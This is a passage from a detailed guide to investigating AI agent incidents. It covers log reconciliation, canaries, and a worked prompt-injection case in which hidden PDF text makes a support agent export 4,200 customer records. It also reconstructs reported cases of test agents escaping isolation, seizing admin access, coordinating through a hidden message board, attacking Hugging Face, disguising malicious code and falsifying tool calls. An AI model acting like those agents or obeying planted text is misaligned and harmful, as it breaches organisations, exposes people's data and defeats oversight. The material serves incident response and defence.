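100,000 × 0.005 = 500 unmatched records from lost telemetry
500 + 1 real case = 501 alerts, of which 1 is real
```

If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, checking the day's alerts takes more than 80 hours. If the logging system loses 0.01% of records, it produces 10 false alarms, so one of the 11 alerts is real and checking them all takes less than two hours.

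Even those odds are optimistic, because most organisations won't have a real case every day. The table adds a more realistic rate and the results if the program compares only the calls that change or export data, assumed here to be 2,000 of the 100,000.

| Calls compared | Entries lost | False alarms a day | Share real, with one case a day | Share real, with one case in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
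| All 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 1 in 501 | 1 in 50,001 |
| All 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 2,000 that change or export data | 0.5% | 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 2,000 that change or export data | 0.01% | 0.2 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 21 |

Restricting the comparison to important calls helps as much as cutting losses fiftyfold, and is usually much easier. But it misses an agent that only reads things it shouldn't, so the comparison should also include calls to tools that return sensitive records.

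Before relying on these alerts, the organisation has to fix the ordinary causes of unmatched records. The worst is random sampling. If the operator keeps one trace in ten, 90,000 calls a day will have no trace, so the harness must keep at least a short entry for every call. People and scheduled jobs that use the same tools need their own credentials, or their work will look like agent calls with no run. The harness and the servers should also keep each entry on disk until the log store confirms receipt, so that entries aren't lost when the store is busy or restarts.

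Missing log entries often come in clusters. If a server restarts and loses 400 entries in a minute, the program should report one outage instead of 400 suspicious calls. Someone should still check that minute in the database's audit log, since an intruder could have caused the restart. If the identity log is missing the entry for a token, every call with that token can look forged, so the program should report each token only once.

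Until little telemetry is being lost, the number of unmatched records is more useful as a daily measure of how well the logging system is working than as a source of alerts. The search for a refusal followed by success can start sooner because it relies on two entries that were both recorded. Lost telemetry can make it miss cases but can't produce false matches.

OpenAI screens its agents' activity in stages to cope with false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight automatic checks flag any activity that might be a problem, and language models then examine it. OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the first stage did not flag. If that sample contained two real cases, the first stage probably missed about 40. A wrong match produces no alert, so an organisation that compares records can similarly check a few dozen apparently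 matched calls by hand each week.

### Testing with planted calls

An organisation can also measure how well the comparison works by using the test calls that check the links between its logs. Suppose agents can use 40 tools. A tester makes five harmless calls to each: one that succeeds, one that fails, one that the server refuses, one that the harness sends twice, and one that runs in parallel with another call. Each call includes a unique invented value. The tester keeps the list of calls and gives a colleague only the changes or log entries to explain.

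| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls joined | Planted calls with the right entry in every expected record, divided by all planted calls | 188 of 200, or 94% |
| Tools covered | Tools with all five calls joined, divided by all tools the agents can use | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Time to name the run | From the start of the search to the correct run identifier | 6 minutes in the median case, 3 hours in the slowest |

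In this example, ten of the 12 failures occurred because two local servers sent nothing to the central log. Agents could use these two tools without leaving any central record, which a reader who saw only the 94% could mistake for occasional lost entries. If one of them exports customer data, it needs fixing first. Two other tools didn't log refusals. The tester should also count calls that the colleague attributed to the wrong run, because that mistake could lead the organisation to stop an agent that wasn't responsible and leave the responsible one running.

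The list of tools must come from the agents' settings and a network scan, because a tool that logs nothing won't appear in the logs. Suppliers' coverage figures need similar care. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors all its internal deployments that use tools. That figure counts deployments, so an outsider can't use it to work out what share of tool calls the monitors receive.

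Two hundred calls are too few to measure small losses. If the system loses 0.5% of entries, there is a 37% chance that all 200 will arrive. To be 95% confident that the loss is below 0.5%, an operator needs about 600 planted calls without a miss, or about 30,000 for 0.01%. A script can reach 30,000 in a month by making 1,000 harmless calls a day.

The tester should plant mismatches too. For example, a test agent can use its token after its run has ended, or repeat a refused call under a second test identity. The tester should mainly measure how long the alert takes to reach a person. The security team shouldn't know the date of the test, and the calls shouldn't carry a label such as `test=true`, because a filter may discard labelled calls.

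Another useful trap is a canary, a fake credential or file that no task requires. If someone uses a fake administrator's key, the alert is almost certainly worth investigating, however unreliable the rest of the telemetry is. An agent that never finds the key won't trigger an alert, so the lack of one means little. Canaries are among ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in October for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend testing the monitors by attacking them, and checking that logging works before restarting agents after an incident.

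An organisation can test its monitoring by replaying a past incident. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened. Stronger evidence came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

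Infosecurity Magazine suggests picking one consequential action an agent took last week and explaining it using only existing records. Nobody prepared for that action, so the exercise tests the logging as it normally runs.

### What raised the alarm in three incidents

The table shows how three organisations discovered unauthorised actions by agents in 2026. None of them was first alerted by continuous comparison of the records.

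| Incident | First known action | What raised the alarm | Date of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | General network monitoring | 28 July |
| Hacking tests of Anthropic's models | April | A review of old model traces | 23 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | A review of past runs at OpenAI | By 12 August |

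In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the exercise began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The network record showed that something was wrong, but the staff needed the model trace to find out what the agent was doing.

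AISI then searched the traces of all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. It acknowledges that monitoring built to watch the exercise live could have caught the behaviour sooner. Matching calls to log entries probably wouldn't have caught it, because the agents used a connection that AISI had allowed, so the traces and the network traffic would have matched. The actions didn't fit the task, since an agent attacking a simulated company has no need to create several GitHub accounts and pressure a volunteer to accept its code.

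One agent also published the login for its GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's identity log couldn't have listed that account, because the agent created it on GitHub's system. But searching the traces of supposedly separate runs for the account name would have revealed the connection. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had live monitoring and tighter internet controls in place before it resumed its highest-risk tests.

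After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins at three organisations, in six runs. Anthropic found the first suspicious traces on the day the review began, at least 12 weeks after the earliest break-in. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

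A simple comparison of the model traces with the network log could have revealed these cases much earlier. According to the instructions in the traces, the agents had no internet access, so any outside connection in the network log would have contradicted them. The test machines were in fact connecting to real companies. Anthropic lists live monitoring of the test logs and closer review of traces or network logs among the measures that could have helped. In all four runs against one company, the model's written reasoning also showed that it eventually recognised that the system was real.

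In one incident, the Python package registry PyPI automatically removed a malicious package that an Anthropic model had uploaded, though 15 real systems had already run it. PyPI's record could show that the package was dangerous, but identifying the run that made it would require Anthropic's traces.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, later attributed its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem in one test scenario. The article asks whether a testing company could tell a customer, months later, which runs had used a faulty configuration. Answering that question is another good drill, because the company can do it only if each run's record includes the configuration.

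In the Medicare case, the agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a different agency. This resembles a refusal followed by success, except that the two events happened at separate organisations. Neither organisation could have connected them from its own logs, but OpenAI's record of the run should have contained both.

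The portal's identity log would have been little help, because the agent got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent also created a small test file on the server, so a record of unexpected file changes might have exposed it. The Australian government hasn't explained why nothing exposed the agent, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

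OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI has since started watching for unauthorised internet use while tests are running. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this helped OpenAI warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 for similar cases, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

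## Investigating an agent incident step by step

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on security incidents. Under this guidance, investigators should establish the order of events, the systems involved and the underlying cause. It leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often and vary too much between organisations, so a company that runs agents has to write its own.

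The following invented case shows how such a procedure can work. A company that sells kitchen appliances has an agent, `support-helper`, that answers customers' tickets. At 14:26 on 22 September 2026, the investigator on duty receives an alert about an export of 4,200 customer records at 14:03.

### Preserving the records

Some evidence lasts for months and some for only minutes, so the investigator should copy the shortest-lived evidence first. *Incident Response*, a set of Portland State University course notes, likewise advises preserving volatile evidence first if at all possible. An agent's volatile evidence includes the harness's memory, its temporary files and the list of running programs. An operator can often pause a virtual machine and copy its memory. If that isn't possible and the agent is still doing damage, disconnecting the machine from the network destroys less evidence than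 switching it off.

Restarting a misbehaving agent before looking for the cause, as people often do, can erase the record. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts to resets of the containers the agents ran in.

Next, the investigator copies the model traces, tool logs and identity log, and suspends automatic deletion. This company keeps its identity log for only 30 days, so each day of delay would lose another day of approval records. The investigator also copies the ticket, its attachment and the exported file, because someone could still change them.

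Nelson and colleagues recommend recording the investigators' own actions too. A digest of each copied file, with a note of who copied it and when, is a good start. Without a record of their actions, a colleague could later mistake the investigators' searches of the customer database for an intruder's.

### Containing the agent

Investigators sometimes have reason to wait before stopping a human intruder. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations that divert an attacker to an isolated system to gather more evidence, but warn that the delay can give the attacker time to compromise other systems. Investigators have less reason to wait with an agent, because they can usually rerun its recorded input later.

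The tool log shows that the export used the token `tok-e619`. The investigator revokes it and the refresh token that could be used to get a new one, but the customer server checks signatures locally, so it will accept `tok-e619` until it expires at 15:02, 36 minutes after the alert. The investigator therefore blocks the token at the gateway and turns off `export_customers` for every agent. Infosecurity Magazine also recommends a tested procedure for cancelling queued actions, such as replies that the ticket system hasn't sent yet.

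Nobody knows yet why the export happened, so the investigator pauses all runs of `support-helper`. Revoking one token would leave the other runs active, because they have their own tokens. Customers will wait longer for answers, but the delay is reasonable when 4,200 records may have left the company. Stopping one run would be enough if the incident were a single wrong address.

### Working back from the export

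The best starting point is the most reliable fact available. This is usually an effect in the log of the system that carried out the action, because the agent has little control over that log. The model's closing summary here is "I have answered the warranty question", which doesn't mention the export. The customer server's tool log has this entry:

```
14:03:05  export_customers  status=active  rows=4200  ok
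          token=tok-e619  caller=rep-42  file=export-5531.csv
```

The account `rep-42` belongs to a support employee. From this entry alone, she appears to have exported the records herself. The investigator then looks up the token in the identity log:

```
14:02:15  issue  token=tok-e619  run=run-7304
          user=rep-42  actor=support-helper  expires=15:02:15
          scope=tickets:read,tickets:write,customers:read,customers:export
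```

This changes the conclusion, because the authorisation server issued the token to an agent acting for the employee. The customer server had logged only her name. The token's scope allowed the export, so the server was right to accept it. The investigator still doesn't know whether she asked for the export or whether someone copied the token. The run identifier leads to the model trace:

```
14:02:11  task              "Answer ticket 88120"
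14:02:30  read_ticket       88120
14:02:44  read_attachment   claim-form.pdf
14:03:04  export_customers  status=active
          result=100 rows, file=export-5531.csv
14:03:31  reply_to_ticket   88120  attach=export-5531.csv
          result=saved
14:03:53  run ended
```

(The trace shows 100 rows because the harness shortens long results before the model receives them.)

The employee asked only for an answer to a ticket. The investigator now has to read everything the model received before the export, including its standing instructions and tool definitions. Stopping at the first odd sentence is risky, since there may be another. Page 3 of the PDF contains white text on a white background, which a person opening the file wouldn't notice. The trace shows it as ordinary text, a request for whoever handles the claim to attach a list of all active customers "for verification". The employee now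 looks like a victim of the attack.

Finding the exact source can be much harder than this. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research agent that produced a report with false information. Its log ruled out altered web pages and fabrication by the model, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the suspected cause. But the log didn't show which function call had loaded the bad file. It eliminated only 377 of the 1,895 calls in the program's code that could have brought in outside content.

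Their tool, Origin, analyses an application's source code to narrow the search. In tests on eight attacks, an analyst using it identified the right call every time. However, Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, whereas the model in `support-helper` chooses each step itself. For an agent like this, the harness can log the name and digest of every document it gives the model.

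Cai and colleagues also point out that an attacker may plant text in an agent's memory during one run and have it take effect in another. If the suspicious text came from memory, the investigator has to find the run that stored it. Here the text came directly from the PDF, so the investigator can move on to where the file went. The ticket system's log has two entries:

```
14:03:32  reply  ticket=88120  attach=export-5531.csv  token=tok-e619
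14:03:33  email  to=ticket-author  attachments=1  status=queued
```

The model received only the word "saved", but the ticket system emails every reply to the person who opened the ticket. The email provider confirms that it delivered the message at 14:03:40, so the customer records have reached an outsider's mailbox.

### Searching for everything else

By now the story makes sense, and it would be natural to stop. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. The investigator therefore searches all the records for the token, the run, the PDF's digest, the exported file and the ticket's author. The search for the token finds a later call:

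```
14:09:17  get_customer  2210  ok  token=tok-e619  caller=rep-42
```

The request came more than five minutes after the first run ended. The harness probably reused that run's token for `run-7306`, another run for the same employee on the same machine. The trace of `run-7306` contains the same request one second earlier, and the identity log has no token for `run-7306`. Without this trace, the request's timing would suggest a stolen token.

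This discovery weakens an earlier step, because if two runs shared `tok-e619`, the token alone isn't enough to identify which of them made the export. However, the customer server assigned the name `export-5531.csv`, and the same name appears in the result that `run-7304` received, which confirms that `run-7304` made the export.

The PDF's digest leads to a second copy in ticket 88107, from the same author. Another agent, `billing-helper`, had read it for the same employee and had also tried to export the customer list:

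```
13:41:26  export_customers  refused  reason=scope
          token=tok-e588  caller=rep-42
```

Two gaps remain. The file store doesn't log downloads, so the investigator can't tell whether anyone else opened the exported file. The identity log starts on 23 August, so it doesn't include the earlier approval for `customers:export`. The settings history shows that a developer added this permission in June for a one-off report, which probably explains the approval. Such gaps are common. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an automated system for investigating attacks, lists missing log data among the main reasons investigations fail.

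### Building one timeline

The investigator puts all the events in one timeline, after correcting for differences between the clocks, and gives the source of each. Each link also gets a mark:

- Proven: a reliable record documents the link directly, or two records share an identifier that the agent couldn't have forged.
- Likely: the evidence fits, and the investigator has checked the obvious alternatives.
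- Assumed: no record shows the link, but the investigator treats it as true for now.

| Time | Event | Source | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A developer gives `support-helper` permission to export | Settings history | Likely source of the token's scope |
| 13:41:26 | The server refuses an export by `billing-helper` | Tool log and model trace | Likely result of the same PDF |
| 14:02:15 | The authorisation server issues `tok-e619` for `run-7304` | Identity log | Proven |
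| 14:02:44 | The model receives the hidden text | Model trace | Likely cause of the export |
| 14:03:05 | The agent exports 4,200 records | Tool log | Proven, through the file name |
| 14:03:40 | The email provider delivers the file | Provider's log | Proven |
| Later | The ticket's author opens the file | None | Assumed |
| 14:09:17 | `run-7306` uses the same token | Tool log and model trace | Likely |

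People tend to drop these marks when they shorten the findings for managers. "The PDF probably caused the export" becomes "the PDF caused the export", and nobody runs the test that could show whether it did. The investigator should keep the marks in every version.

Replaying the run with and without the hidden text, using invented customer data, could strengthen the evidence linking the PDF to the export. But replays can be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues tried to test the cause of one incident in their simulated bank by removing the suspected source. The incident didn't recur in two attempts with the source or in two without it, so they couldn't tell whether the source mattered.

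### Notifying other people

Notification should begin before the timeline is complete. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the regulator. Nelson and colleagues advise notifying affected third parties as the law, regulators and contracts require.

In this case, the company should contact the 4,200 customers. It should also tell the ticket system's supplier, because the attacker may have sent the same PDF to other companies, and the supplier can search for it. The first message can be short, but it should give the time, the affected system, the identifiers to search for and the facts that are still uncertain. The company shouldn't wait to find out whether the attacker opened the file, since it may never know.

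### What part of the evidence would have suggested

An investigator with only the model trace would have found the hidden text quickly. But the trace shows a result of 100 rows and a "saved" reply from the ticket system, so the investigator could reasonably have concluded that the incident involved 100 customers and that the file was still inside the company. The other 4,100 customers would have received no warning. The trace also doesn't show the unnecessary permission, so the company might have deleted the PDF and left `support-helper` able to export the list again.

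An investigator with only the tool and identity logs would have suspected the employee of stealing data, or a thief of using her account. An agent acting for her tried to export the customer list at 13:41, and the server refused. About 22 minutes later, another of her agents exported the list and emailed it to an outsider. Someone then used the same token after the run had ended. The company might have suspended her and replaced her credentials but left the PDF in the ticket queue for the next agent to read.

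### Telling four causes apart

Planted instructions, model error, excessive permission and a stolen token can all produce the same line in a tool log. The table lists the evidence that usually distinguishes these causes.

| Cause | Model trace | Tool and identity logs | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Outside text asks for the action before the model requests it | A valid token, used from the usual machine | Replay with and without the text |
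| Model error | Nothing in the input asks for the action | A valid token, used from the usual machine | Replay the unchanged input and look for an earlier misunderstanding |
| Excessive permission | The agent completes an action that its task didn't require | A scope wider than the task needs | Check whether a narrower token would have stopped the action |
| Stolen token | No run requested the call | An unfamiliar machine, or use after the run ended | Search every trace for the call, after checking that tracing was on |

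The investigator should also check whether the user simply asked for the action.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which fall into three groups. The first is how developers built the system, such as its training or standing instructions. The second is the agent's circumstances, including its task, the available tools and the information it receives. The third is the agent's own mistakes in understanding, deciding or acting. Under this scheme, planted instructions and excessive permission both belong to the second group, and one incident can easily involve both.

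The invented case involved both the PDF and an excessive permission. Two agents read the same PDF and tried to export the list, but only the one with permission succeeded. The company should therefore remove both the PDF and the permission. Excessive permission rarely explains why an agent acted, but it often determines how much damage the action caused, so it is worth checking in every incident.

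The scheme that Ezell and colleagues propose doesn't obviously cover stolen tokens, because the agent may have done nothing. The investigator should try to rule out theft before asking why the agent acted. A matching trace doesn't completely rule out theft, because a thief could use the token while the agent is working.

Model error is often the hardest cause to establish, because the harmful step may result from a much earlier mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs. In the runs with every step labelled, one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of results. The test still scored the run as a success. An investigator who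 suspects model error should therefore read backwards from the damage to the first decision that was wrong given the evidence the model had at the time.

### How far to trust AI tools with long transcripts

A person can read the trace of `run-7304` in a few minutes, but many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to go through them, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 in free credits. They think the investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI.

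But the reading agents made serious errors. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the reading agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. Using a different model for at least a second reading would reduce this risk.

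Tests also show that models are poor at finding where a run first went wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave this task to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, using runs that people had already labelled. The best results were 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error was about 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should still read the steps around a model's choice of the first mistake before accepting it.

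A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task found first mistakes better than the six larger ones, and it also worked on scientific tasks that weren't in its training data. But a high score can be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained models on runs in which other researchers had inserted an error. These models found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 56% to 59% for three models without such training. But in those runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after that point, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A company that buys such a tool should test it on its own agents' runs.

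AI tools have a different weakness with operating-system logs, where they often raise false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025. In one set of harmless activity, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 116 of 145 log portions as attacks, while GPT-5 marked 12. The models were best at detecting data theft, and when they correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate. They can therefore suggest where to look, but someone should confirm an attack before suspending an employee or shutting down a service.

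An investigator can answer many questions without a language model. An ordinary search can find every log entry with `tok-e619` or the first appearance of `export-5531.csv`. In the banking study, Yun and colleagues wrote a simple program that matched values and looked up labels in a table. It answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, in all 64 cases. Even with the complete table, the two language models each got between 12 and 16 of the 64 wrong. Agreement between the models doesn't reliably confirm an answer either. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct answer even though the evidence didn't support it.

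When an investigator uses a language model, the model should give the record identifier and the exact line behind each finding, so that a program can check that the line exists. A person then needs to judge whether the line supports the finding. It also helps to include a few transcripts with known answers and to read a sample of those in which the model found nothing. Wijk and colleagues also used a sample to check their collection for missing transcripts. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

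A model that reads a trace will also read any instructions planted in it, so it should work on copies and have no tool that can send data or change records. In the kitchen company's case, the investigator could use such a model to search the other tickets for hidden text that makes the same request in different words. A search for the PDF's digest would miss that text.

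## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from the records

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, although its records already contained much of the evidence.

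### One credential for many runs

The agents worked in separate containers, and OpenAI let them install software through Artifactory, a service that fetches packages from the internet and keeps copies of them. OpenAI explains that, by design, many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. They needed no security flaw for this, because the shared credential already allowed them to write files. (OpenAI's event table has an even earlier entry, a file that agents wrote there on 20 April.)

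OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find running services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

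Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. Responders who investigated the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI started a rebuilt service on 6 July, without the shared credential, and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

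According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board at that time. The 27 June responders had found it, so their finding apparently didn't reach those leaders. More logging would not have solved this. The conclusions from one alert need to be recorded where the people handling the next one will read them.

### The attack and the first inquiries

The table gives the main events in UTC, with the organisations whose records later helped to establish them.

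| Time | Event | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory | OpenAI |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run commands on an outside machine, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open | OpenAI, and the machine's own logs |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it found in a public dataset | OpenAI |
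| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns confidential settings | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | Hugging Face, and the outside machine's logs |

OpenAI's event table lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. When the disclosure was published on 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and had concluded that autonomous agents were responsible. But it didn't know which model they used, or even whether that model was hosted or available for anybody to download. Its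 logs contained the agents' commands but not their exchanges with a model.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. In hindsight, OpenAI also had good reason to check its own agents. Twelve days earlier, it had found that something in its test environment had seized administrator control of Artifactory, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by agents that seemed to run on a security-research harness. Searching recent ExploitGym traces for Hugging Face's name would probably have revealed the connection that day. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

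### How the two inquiries met

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls by accounts associated with Artifactory. The calls came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but the alert led OpenAI to discover its role in that break-in, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

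Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. An investigator who relied on that tool's later records would have to check that the agents hadn't used those credentials to interfere with it.

The responders then followed the agents' files to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1". The agents had stored stolen credentials and other material there. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own inquiry.

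Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and describes this reply as how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. The replaced credentials alone were weaker evidence than that suggests, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution and could have replaced a credential that nobody had stolen. OpenAI's report more cautiously treats the match as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

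Hugging Face then supplied two further matches, as its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's internal package service, Artifactory, and the same storage account. The account alone would not have been conclusive, because its password was already public and a stranger could have used it. Together, the three matches made a strong case, because a stranger would have been unlikely to use that account, take the same credentials and also leave that hostname in Hugging Face's records.

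Nobody had designed any of these values as a shared identifier. Each company had part of the evidence for days, but their staff saw the connection only when they compared what they had. Hugging Face's public disclosure omitted the hostname and the storage account. Publishing such details can expose an innocent party or warn an attacker, but a victim can send them privately to companies that might be able to search their own logs. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

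### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published a full account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The agents had given most of their commands through the outside machine, so Hugging Face's own logs were only part of the record. While stopping the intrusion, the company's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of the investigation. Investigators matched the recovered logs to the agents' commands and then to entries in Hugging Face's systems. The agents had encrypted many of their files and split them into pieces, but the investigators deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

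noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These add up to 17,613, exactly the total in Hugging Face's online replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The first two days account for 4,914 actions, or 28%. In OpenAI's timeline, confidential data first left Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions came before the break-in itself. The total includes only the actions that investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

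Hugging Face was in the best position to establish what the agents had reached. It found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

The two companies' accounts depend partly on each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so where the two agree, one may have learned the fact from the other. A threat-intelligence service outside both companies made a smaller record. The agents had passed commands and results to one another through public repositories on Hugging Face, and the service happened to be copying two of those repositories at the time. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a catalogue of 544 files and other objects, of which the service retrieved 510. The upload times run from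 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July, and the earliest is 55 minutes after the first command in OpenAI's timeline. The record covers less than a tenth of the campaign, but it includes many of the agents' own tools and results, in a copy the agents could not reach.

The investigators at Hugging Face also had trouble finding a model to help them, because the safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the attack commands in the logs. They then used GLM-5.2, which had no such filter and ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs stayed inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem at OpenAI until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for hacking. An organisation that expects to analyse attacks with a language model should choose one in advance and test it on real attack logs.

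### Reading the agents' messages and transcripts

METR and Redwood Research started their investigation with records from the agents' side. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and the transcripts of about 1,300 runs.

The message board was an unusual tool log in which agents posted by creating folders in Artifactory's cache and putting the message in the folder's name. OpenAI's copy of that part of the cache had about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with "zz", a prefix the agents used to mark their messages. Many were fragments of larger files, and the researchers pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

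The agents signed their messages with names they made up, such as PHASEONE10841. These names help readers follow a conversation, but any agent could have used them. To establish which agent wrote a message, the researchers had to find the transcript containing the action that posted it.

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the board's location in the cache. This search would miss an agent that communicated only in some other way. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but the agents also exchanged some files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets.

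The transcripts had other gaps:

- They gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times.
- Resets of the containers had removed parts of many transcripts, and some ended too early. The researchers believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
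- Some also contained falsified tool calls.

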